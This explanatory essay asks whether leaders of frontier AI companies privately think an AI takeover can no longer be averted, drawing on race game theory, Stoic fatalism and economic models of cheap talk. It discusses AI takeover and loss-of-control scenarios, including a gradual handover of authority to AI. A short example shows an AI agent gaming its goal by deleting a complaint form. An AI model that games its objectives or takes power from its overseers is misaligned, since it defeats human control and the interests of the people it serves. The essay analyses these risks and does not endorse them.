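# Do leading AI developers privately believe it is already too late to avert an AI takeover?

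## The suspicion and the background to it

A few companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Their leaders publicly admit that the project is dangerous but maintain that they can manage the danger. Some people who follow the field suspect that these leaders privately believe AI systems will end up running human affairs and that it is already too late to prevent this.

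The suspicion bundles four claims together:

1. An AI takeover will happen.
2. Nothing that anyone can still do would prevent it.
3. The leaders of the top AI companies believe both of these things.
4. They say otherwise in public.

The suspicion is that the leaders of AI companies believe a takeover is coming and can't be stopped, but won't admit it. Whether that is fair depends only on what those few people believe and what they say about it, not on whether a takeover is actually coming. A chief executive could sincerely expect a takeover that never happens, or be unworried about one that is certain. Arguments about how dangerous AI is, however good, therefore settle little about what its makers think. A leader who thought it was too late might also say so openly, in which case there would be no hidden belief to suspect.

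### The companies and their leaders

The suspicion concerns the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In late 2026 five of them dominate the discussion. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Sundar Pichai is Google's chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, where Alexandr Wang leads the AI work. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, merged it into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence that October, though the old name is still used.

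All five companies, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a one-page set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House on September 29, 2026. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Pichai among the executives who met President Trump, with Greg Brockman representing OpenAI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the journalist Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The pact does not use those words, but if that summary is right about the optimism, these executives have reason to sound optimistic to please the president as well as investors.

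Their characters also affect how much outsiders trust what they say. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, summarized the portraits of three of them in *The AGI Chronicles*, a book by the journalist Kevin Roose. In his summary, Amodei believes he is building something like the atomic bomb and must get there before someone reckless does, Hassabis is a scientist in a race he never wanted, and Altman's former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. These accounts are third-hand and aren't about takeovers, but complaints like the one about Altman make people doubt reassuring statements.

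### The vocabulary

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A system that could also out-argue the best lawyers and design better engines than the best engineers would be getting there. (American officials now use the phrase much more broadly. On the day of the White House pact, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, so a government document on the subject may concern nothing more exotic than a chatbot.)

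*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Suppose a shop wants happier customers and tells its AI agent to reduce complaints. The agent removes the complaint form from the website, which lowers the number of complaints without making customers any happier.

That is only a nuisance in a weak system, because someone notices and puts the form back. *Loss of control* is the state in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that decide what happens. It can occur without anything going wrong. If AI balanced a country's electricity grid so fast and so intricately that no engineer could step in without blacking out the cities, the country would have lost control of its grid, even if the grid ran perfectly.

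In an *AI takeover*, humans lose control of society as a whole to AI. This can happen by force or by gradual handover, and people may well survive it. For example, a parliament might still meet and vote, but on AI-written budgets that no member understands well enough to amend and no government dares to reject.

The industry argued about the handover version in the autumn of 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Proponents compare it to giving up driving once self-driving cars have the better safety record. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic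 CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Whoever is right about Anthropic, the dispute shows that a person can expect a takeover without dreading it.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems designing better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. Anthropic is a partial example. The company said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026 and speeds up the development of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). The process is not fully automated as long as people choose what to build and check the results. If AI systems took over those tasks, progress could become too fast for anyone to inspect, and people who thought they had years to prevent a takeover might have much less time.

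*p(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figures are hard to compare because people differ over what counts as doom, by what date, and whether to assume that anyone builds superintelligence. They also don't measure belief in a takeover, since a person who expects machines to take charge and treat people kindly could give a low p(doom) and still think a takeover nearly certain.

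### Building what they fear

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in California, declared in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the accompanying text, the statement was kept short because people in the field found it hard to voice their most serious worries, and the organizers wanted it to be common knowledge that many experts shared them.

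Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the statement. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern AI, and senior people at Microsoft and Google. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, noted that Meta was absent. Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are listed among the prominent signatories. Musk is not, though in March of that year, the month he founded xAI, he had signed a separate letter calling for a halt to advanced AI training.

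The sentence is weaker than its reputation suggests, since it contains no probability and no policy. Read literally, it also contradicts the idea that it is already too late, because making the risk a global priority only makes sense if people can reduce it. But it put the heads of three leading laboratories on record as thinking that the technology they were building might kill everyone.

Some leaders have since estimated the risk. Musk has put the risk that AI destroys the world as high as 20%, and Amodei has given a p(doom) of 10–25%, according to Axios' *What if they're right?*. Amodei later gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Altman and Hassabis have said only that the risk is above zero.

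None of the leaders has stopped building AI. Axios asked its readers whether they would get on a plane at those odds, and then whether they would build the plane and let other people on, which is closer to the leaders' position.

Some answers to this don't involve a secret. According to VandeHei, Amodei likens himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and decided that once the blueprint was out, America had to build the bomb or lose to Nazi Germany. By that reasoning, somebody will build advanced AI, and a careful builder is better than a careless one. Pichai has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that the higher it climbs, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. Both answers assume that people can still affect the outcome.

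One bleak explanation for why AI developers keep building a technology they fear is that they think it is already too late to avert a takeover. Someone who believes this loses nothing by building superintelligence and may as well get there first. Much of the suspicion's appeal is that it would explain the developers' behavior so neatly, but an ordinary mixture of ambition and hope would explain it too.

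### September 2026

For years p(doom) was a topic for specialists. That changed in the second week of September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed it. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Within two days, Coxon had explained the warning on CNN and Hinton had told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction.

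Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on the subject. However, Hall (2026) wrote in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.

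Part of the shock arose because people inside and outside AI laboratories understood p(doom) differently. Axios noted that within a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders heard a safety warning and wanted to know why the people giving it were still at work.

### Two opposite accusations

Contributors to LessWrong, where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, now openly wonder what the heads of the AI companies think in private, and note that there is little to go on beyond a few vague and hopeful essays. One contributor, Williams (2026), argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers could reasonably infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports a handover.

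In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that there is a "silent consensus" among AI companies that machines will replace people as the driving force behind society. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged listeners to reject it. The Harvard Crimson covered the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The consensus Ball described is close to what AI leaders are suspected of believing, but he was describing the mood of the industry, which doesn't show what Altman or Hassabis thinks.

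Some critics accuse AI leaders of exaggerating the danger to sell their products, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful, which appeals to investors. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accused the industry's "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Many people also took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, for calculated fear marketing. Amodei had complained earlier that everyone assumes both optimists and doomers are exaggerating, and that nobody asks what follows if they are right.

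Other critics accuse the leaders of hiding how frightened they are. Coxon wrote in a September post that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing fear to their colleagues. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the post and replies from other insiders who agreed. Mowshowitz (2026) made a related complaint in *Being Against Handoverism*, that most AI leaders know people do not want a handover, have no better plan, and offer agreeable talk about democracy instead. According to Mills, some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to machines because they fear it feeds a public backlash, which would give them a motive for discretion.

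If the leaders are exaggerating, they are less worried than they sound, whereas hiding something would mean they are more worried. The suspicion that they think it is already too late is the most extreme version of the concealment charge. It also adds the claim that they are resigned to a takeover, which doesn't follow from their being afraid. The executives in Coxon's account are afraid, but they might be working flat out because they think things can still go well.

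Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to the buyers of its shares, can be used to support both accusations. It included a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu noted from a leaked copy. The company later listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, an occasion pictured in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). Readers who suspect salesmanship can take the warning as a boast, while those who suspect concealment can take it as the one place where lawyers made the company write down what its executives said more gently on television.

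## What "too late to avert" can mean

Suppose a chief executive tells a friend over dinner that "it's going to happen anyway". The remark could express any of five beliefs:

1. Someone will build superintelligence, whatever anyone does to stop it.
2. People will not stay in control of it.
3. The loss of control will be catastrophic.
4. I cannot prevent it.
5. Nobody can prevent it.

A person can hold each of these beliefs without holding the next, though people often treat them as one. An engineer might be sure that superintelligence is coming, because too many countries want it, and just as sure that alignment research will keep it obedient. Musk's remarks on inevitability, taken alone, commit him only to the view that superintelligence is coming. The Anthropic employees who reportedly expect a handover, and often favor one, presumably don't expect a catastrophe. A founder might believe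 that losing control would be catastrophic and that her own company can prevent it by building superintelligence first and carefully. If she later gave up on that plan, she might still think that the American and Chinese governments could prevent a takeover together.

People also don't have to accept the beliefs in order. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They have no doubt that superhuman AI would be catastrophic, but the "if" in the title makes the catastrophe conditional on someone building it, and they campaign to prevent that.

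### A definition of "too late"

It is too late to avert an AI takeover if, even under the best action still available, the probability of avoiding one stays close to zero. In symbols, where *A* is the set of actions that people can still take:

max P(no takeover | *a*) ≈ 0, with the maximum taken over every action *a* in *A*.

A high estimate of the risk doesn't meet this definition. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. But he also wrote that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants a pause in AI development now. He expects a future point when it will be too late to change course, and he fears that experts will still be arguing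 when it comes.

Helplessness doesn't meet the definition either. If the risk were 20% and no action could change it, humanity would still have an 80% chance of avoiding takeover.

The answer also depends on whose actions count. The table below gives the beliefs of two imaginary leaders, and all the numbers are invented.

| Who stops building more powerful AI | Chance of takeover, according to leader A | Chance of takeover, according to leader B |
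|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 97% |
| Leader's own company, alone | 19.5% | 97% |
| All companies, with governments enforcing it | 2% | 96% |

Leader A thinks that stopping alone would lower the risk by half a percentage point, while a general halt would lower it by 18 points. Leader B thinks that nothing would make much difference. Either could truthfully say "I can't stop it", but only leader B thinks it is too late. To tell them apart, an interviewer would have to ask whether anyone could stop it.

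"I can't stop it" is also a poor excuse for leader A. If a takeover would kill everyone on Earth, closing the company would save about 40 million lives on average by lowering the risk half a percentage point.

Some talk of missed deadlines is about research, and it is easy to mistake for the claim that it is too late to avert a takeover. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a leading critic of the industry, describes a turning point before the loss of control itself, when people have less time left before they lose control than they need to work out how to keep it. Most of the people Russell talks to say this point has already passed, according to *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels's article about a podcast Russell recorded in 2026.

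That is alarming, but people can change both times. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the control problem needs ten years of work and the laboratories are five years from the dangerous level. A six-year pause in building stronger systems would leave a year to spare if safety research continued.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Leader A's company achieves little by stopping alone because its rivals carry on, probably with its former customers and engineers. The standard model of this kind of trap in game theory is the *prisoner's dilemma*. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on labor markets and AI governance, calls it the "canonical coordination failure". Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected.

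Here is the AI version. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with your company's score first and your rival's second.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is your better choice whether or not your rival pauses. If it pauses, you get the market to yourself, and if it races, pausing would put you out of business. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both race and end up with a payoff of 2, when you could both have had 3 by pausing.

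Russell thinks the heads of the AI companies are stuck in that bottom right-hand corner. In an interview at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he said he believed each of them "wants to disarm" but could not do so "unilaterally". Fortune (2026) reported his reasons, which were that competitors would quickly take the company's place and investors would throw the chief executive out. Courthouse News, covering the same interview, added that some executives had said this publicly and others had told him in private.

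Russell had already described one such conversation to Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. A chief executive whom Russell would not name had told him that the companies were in an arms race, that no single one could pull out and that only government could end it, through effective regulation. In the podcast that Gardels wrote about, Russell said the executive expects no government to step in until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regards that as the best case. In the other case the executive described, governments stay out and something much bigger and perhaps irreversible happens later.

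Russell heard this firsthand, so it is better evidence than gossip. But nobody can check it without a name, and a chief executive loses nothing by telling a prominent critic that he would stop if he could. If the executive meant it, he believes "I cannot prevent it" but rejects "nobody can prevent it", because he thinks a government could end the race, though he doubts that one will do so in time.

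A person can therefore expect a takeover without thinking it is too late to avert one. Suppose someone thinks a takeover is 95% likely if the race continues and 5% likely if governments halt it, and sees a one in twenty chance of a halt. Their overall probability of a takeover is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 5%, or 90.5%. They are close to despair, but still think a halt would probably prevent a takeover.

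How reassuring this is depends on what counts as an "available" action. The definition above requires only that people could take it if they chose to. A cynic would reply that a treaty no government will ever sign isn't available in any useful sense. After a few years of failed lobbying, a chief executive could easily go from believing that nobody will act to believing that nobody can, without noticing the difference.

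### Where the model fails

The simple prisoner's dilemma describes a single decision by players who cannot make binding promises, but AI companies make a long series of decisions under governments that could bind them. The scores in the table may also be wrong.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on rivalry between states, argues that the race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a *trust dilemma*, in which each player prefers to cooperate unless the other defects. In the table, pausing together scores 4 and racing against a paused rival scores only 3, since the winner may lose control of what it has built. The game then has two *Nash equilibria*, outcomes in which neither player can gain by changing course alone. In one, both pause, and in the other, both race. A prisoner's dilemma has only the second, which is why it seems so hopeless.

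A leader is playing one or the other of the two games depending on how dangerous they think it is to win. Suppose a joint pause is worth *R* to a company, a safe victory is worth *W*, and a takeover is worth nothing. If the winner loses control with probability *p*, racing against a paused rival is worth (1 − *p*)*W*, which is more than *R* only when *p* is below 1 − *R*/*W*. The temptation to race therefore disappears once *p* passes 50% if victory is worth twice as much as a joint pause, or 20% if it is worth only a quarter more.

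This makes it harder to believe that AI leaders both expect a takeover and are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who was nearly certain of a takeover, and dreaded it, would have no reason to race against rivals who had stopped. The prisoner's dilemma fits someone who thinks the risk is moderate and the potential benefit enormous. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also rejects the argument that "if we don't build it, then they will". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

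Repeated dealings also make cooperation easier. AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so one can slow down a little, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't. A company that expects its rivals to retaliate has a reason to cooperate.

Repetition also allows danger to build up, as in the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In each round, players choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development always earns more points, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player is safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player is unsafe. Two unsafe players also score higher than two safe ones, so a single round poses no dilemma.

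The unsafe choice looks better in every round, so the dilemma appears only over the whole race. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by the chance that the accumulated risk doesn't ruin them. Since 59 is about 87% of 68, mutual safety is the better policy once that risk is above roughly 13%. The experiment's main finding is that falling behind drives unsafe development, which suggests that the greatest concern is a company that thinks it is losing.

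The players in a prisoner's dilemma also have no court to enforce their promises. *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that states are in this position because no authority stands above them. American companies are not, since Congress could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI at the same time, and none of them would lose ground to the others.

But they might all lose ground to China. Axios quoted Vice President JD Vance as saying he didn't know whether the government could step in to stop an out-of-control AI, because China might not pause if America did. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cited an expert who thinks a slowdown might be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Negotiators did reach those treaties, so the comparison is less discouraging than it sounds.

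In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They also acknowledged that the world lacks those tools today. The best action still available therefore includes inventing some of the tools it requires.

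The White House was unmoved by the request for joint action. According to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026), its science adviser told the laboratories that they are free to stop if they believe their products are dangerous. That leaves each company to act alone, which in leader A's terms would make a difference of half a percentage point, compared with 18 for joint action.

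Joint action looked a little more likely in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a single Saturday. Three days later the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, which analyses why the laboratories' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. That is a much weaker claim than saying it is too late to avert a takeover.

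### The idle argument

The thought that effort is pointless because the future is already settled is much older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* defines *fatalism* as the view that the future is inevitable and that people are powerless to shape it. One ancient argument for it was known as the idle argument, because anyone who believed it would never do anything. Cicero, in *de Fato*, a treatise on fate from 44 BC, explains it with the example of a sick man:

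- If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
- If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
- You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
- There is therefore no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero points out that the argument doesn't need fate. It works just as well if it has always been either true or false that you will recover from an illness. An AI developer could easily adapt it to argue that machines either will take over or won't, so precautions are either useless or unnecessary.

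The standard reply to the idle argument comes from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate himself. He said some fated outcomes are simple, meaning that they happen whatever you do, as your death will because you are mortal. Others are joined to the things that bring them about. Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, you may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor, in which case you are also fated to call. The idle argument wrongly treats outcomes of this second kind as if they would happen whether or not you act.

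The claim that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does has the same problem. Superintelligence needs builders, just as Milo needs an opponent to wrestle. The claim may well be true of any one company, since the others would carry on, but it can't be true of all the builders together. A forecast that AI will take over may likewise depend partly on the forecaster's expectation that nobody will do much about it.

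Cicero reports that another philosopher, Carneades, thought Chrysippus's reply too hasty, because if earlier causes fix everything, including the decision to call the doctor, then nothing is really in our power. That objection is about free will and doesn't show that the idle argument is right, because a patient who would have died without treatment needed it even if every event has a cause.

Chrysippus's reply shows that "this will happen" doesn't imply "nothing could prevent it", but some illnesses are incurable, and a patient who stops seeing doctors may have understood the diagnosis perfectly well. Similarly, a leader who thinks it is too late to avert an AI takeover needs evidence about AI and governments to show that nothing could prevent it.

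The Stoics also compared man to a dog tied to a moving cart, which ends up in the same place whether it trots along willingly or is dragged. A leader who thought it was too late to avert an AI takeover would see humanity's position in the same way, but could still care a great deal about how humanity goes through it.

### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Critics also object that talk of inevitability helps bring about what it predicts. For example, in the 2015 email to Musk proposing the lab that became OpenAI, Altman reasoned that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it should not be Google. This added another competitor to the race, which gave everyone else more reason to think the race couldn't be stopped.

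This objection has no force in a true prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever you believe about your rival, but in a trust dilemma the better choice depends on that belief. With the scores in the trust dilemma version of the table as payoffs, pausing earns 4 if your rival also pauses and 1 if it races, while racing earns 3 if your rival pauses and 2 if it races. If you think your rival will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* + 1 on average and racing is worth *q* + 2, so pausing is better only if *q* is above one half. Two leaders who each put *q* at 30% will both race, and each will take the other's racing as confirmation of that estimate.

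O'Sullivan's complaint about the industry's "prophets" of inevitability is therefore about the effect of their predictions as well as their tone. If enough people in the industry believe the prophets, the race won't end in a joint pause, even if it could have. Dean Ball's plea at Harvard that his listeners reject the "silent consensus" also makes sense only if people's beliefs can affect what happens.

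Pichai hopes for the reverse. He argues that a growing risk will make humanity rally, and if so, a frightening forecast would help prevent what it predicts. He and the critics could both be right, because a great danger gives people a reason to rally only if they think it is avoidable.

Someone can honestly believe an outcome is inevitable, act on that belief and be right partly because they acted on it, so none of this shows that the belief is insincere. But it does give leaders reasons to be careful about what they say. A leader who privately thought it was too late might keep quiet to avoid discouraging the people still trying, and one who wanted regulators to leave them alone might talk about inevitability without believing in it.

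### Out of time, and still campaigning

The people who come closest to saying publicly that it is too late are mostly outside the companies. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article, Wong (2025) found the most worried campaigners drifting towards "a sort of fatalism". Soares told him that "we've run out of time" to put adequate technological safeguards in place, because the industry was moving too fast. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, another campaigning non-profit, said the world was two years from something it could lose control over.

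Soares thinks it is too late to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it, but that people can still choose not to build it. He has not given up. He told Wong that he was now much more focused on "awareness raising" than on research, and the book with Yudkowsky came out the following month. When Wong asked about the companies' safety measures, Soares said that it was silly to talk about seat belts while driving toward a cliff, a comparison in which the driver can still brake.

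By September 2026 Soares was, if anything, more active. Soares (2026) wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. The title still implies that this can be prevented. Andrea Miotti, who wants governments to ban superintelligence, expressed the same mix of alarm and hope in the headline of a Time essay that month, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

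On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", and wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fools' joke, which leaves open how much of it Yudkowsky meant. If he meant all of it, he had given up on solving alignment, but not necessarily on stopping people from building AI.

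Four years later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's anniversary with a giveaway of a thousand copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", and told readers that "we need all hands on deck". Yudkowsky may have become more hopeful, or he may think that a very small chance is worth fighting for. Someone who gives a campaign one chance in a hundred of succeeding can still think it the best use of their time, so his campaigning doesn't show how far above zero he puts the odds.

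## How far a public statement reveals a private belief

Suppose a chief executive says in an interview that the risk from AI is manageable. She may believe it. If she doesn't, she could have said it for several reasons, some of which don't involve keeping a secret.

### How words and beliefs come apart

A leader who thinks nobody can manage the risk could lie outright and say that someone can. Lying is dangerous when colleagues talk to journalists and emails may end up in court. *Shading*, which means wording a belief more mildly or more strongly than one holds it, is safer. A leader who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% can call the risk "manageable" without saying anything false, because the word doesn't exclude a 30% chance.

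She may also have talked herself into it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 people at four international debating competitions, where speakers are assigned a side at random and have fifteen minutes to prepare. Questioned just before each debate, speakers were already more inclined to believe facts that helped their side, and more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Because the sides were random, the task of arguing must have shifted their beliefs. An hour of hearing the other side didn't undo the shift, and raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Experienced debaters showed a smaller shift in factual beliefs, but not in confidence.

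The effect was only about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies, and the study can't show whether it grows with time. Still, a chief executive may argue one side for ten years, and she gains by believing it. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), by two of the same researchers, reports a laboratory experiment in which people grew more confident about their own test performance when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others, and greater confidence made them more persuasive. Self-deception of this kind counts against the suspicion, because a leader who once thought it was too late might no longer think so after years of assuring investors that it wasn't.

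In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. J. Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance. Belief, in his sense, is involuntary and comes in degrees, while acceptance is a decision to treat something as true when you reason and act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ladder that you may believe is stable but not accept as stable until you have checked, because so much depends on it. The reverse also happens, as when a scientist builds her research on a theory she doubts is literally true.

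An AI leader could treat the claim that alignment is solvable in the same way. Nobody can run an alignment team on the assumption that the work is hopeless, so she accepts that it will succeed, whatever odds she would give in private. When she tells her staff "we will solve this", she isn't lying, just as a football manager isn't lying when he says "we will win on Saturday". Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another, and that doing so isn't just pretence. The same leader might refuse to assume success when she advises a government. She could even believe that it is too late to avert a takeover and still accept, for the purposes of her work, that it isn't, without feeling dishonest.

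Social pressure can also hide a view. The economist Timur Kuran coined *preference falsification* in 1987, and Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes his definition: "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". He uses *knowledge falsification* for misrepresenting what one knows, which is closer to what people suspect of AI leaders. Kuran distinguishes both from self-censorship. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong was censoring himself if he said nothing, and falsifying his preference if he cheered at the rallies.

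Pressure from others could make AI developers sound more or less worried than they are. An executive speaking at the White House might feel obliged to sound hopeful, while an engineer who isn't worried might find it easier to seem so among worried colleagues.

Kuran's theory also explains how opinion can seem to change overnight. If ten employees all think their company is reckless, one might say so whatever the others do, another only once one colleague has, a third only once two have, and so on. When the first speaks, the rest follow, although nobody has changed their mind. Without the first, the other nine stay silent. The rush of warnings after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 may have been such a cascade. But Kuran also observed that after a revolution, people who were content with the old regime pretend they had always opposed it. Fear expressed before it was respectable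 is therefore better evidence of private belief than fear expressed afterwards.

A speaker may also have no clear belief to reveal. *In Between* (2001), a philosophy paper, argues that people are often in an "in-between state of belief", where it is not quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they don't. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel applies the idea to people who sincerely assert one thing but are disposed to act as if the opposite were true. An AI leader might sincerely tell an interviewer that people will stay in control, yet make every plan for his children on the assumption that people will lose it. Even reading all his emails might not show which view he really holds, because he may not fully hold either.

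### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker faces no penalty when it is false. How much you can learn from it depends on how far the speaker's interests match yours. You believe a hiking companion who says the bridge ahead is rotten, because she doesn't want you to fall, but you learn nothing when a poker opponent says he has a strong hand. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes the two extremes: talk can reveal everything when interests coincide and nothing when they are directly opposed.

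*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker whose interests only partly match the listener's. The speaker divides the possibilities into ranges and, in effect, reveals only which range the truth falls in.

For example, suppose the public thinks a leader's private estimate of the risk is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100%. The public wants caution in proportion to the risk, such as 40 units for a risk of 40%, while the leader always wants 10 units less. The public then can't rely on the leader to state an exact figure truthfully. If the public trusted exact figures, a leader who believed 40% would say 30%. Once the public learned to add 10 points, she would say 20%.

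Two vague words can still be credible. She says "manageable" if her estimate is below 70% and "grave" if it is above. The public responds to each word with the middle of its range, which is 35 units of caution for "manageable" and 85 for "grave". A leader whose estimate is exactly 70% would like 60 units, which is equally far from both, so no leader gains by using the wrong word. "Manageable" is then an honest description of any estimate up to 70%. If her wishes differed from the public's by only 2 units, five distinct phrases could be credible. If they differed by 25 units or more, none could, and the public should ignore her.

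A leader who thought it was too late to avert an AI takeover would see no use in caution, so her wishes would differ greatly from the public's. Her reassurances would carry almost no information, and a sensible listener wouldn't treat them as a denial.

Chief executives also talk to several groups at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can make a speaker more honest or less honest. In their example, a firm wants bond-raters to think it is doing well and its union to think it isn't. Neither group has reason to believe what the firm tells it in private, but the firm can't tell both stories in public, so a public announcement may be true.

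An AI leader might face investors who want to hear that the risk is manageable and safety-minded recruits who will only join a company that considers the risk grave. The table shows, in invented units, what she gains or loses by telling each group what she believes instead of the opposite.

| What the leader thinks | Truth to investors | Truth to recruits | Truth to both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
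| The risk is manageable | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| The risk is grave | −3 | +4 | +1 |

In private, she would tell investors that the risk is manageable and recruits that it is grave, whatever she believed. In public, she does better in both rows by being honest. But if the stakes with investors double, as they might before a share sale, admitting to a grave risk loses her 6 with investors and gains her only 4 with recruits. She would then call the risk manageable whatever she believed, so nobody could infer her belief from the statement.

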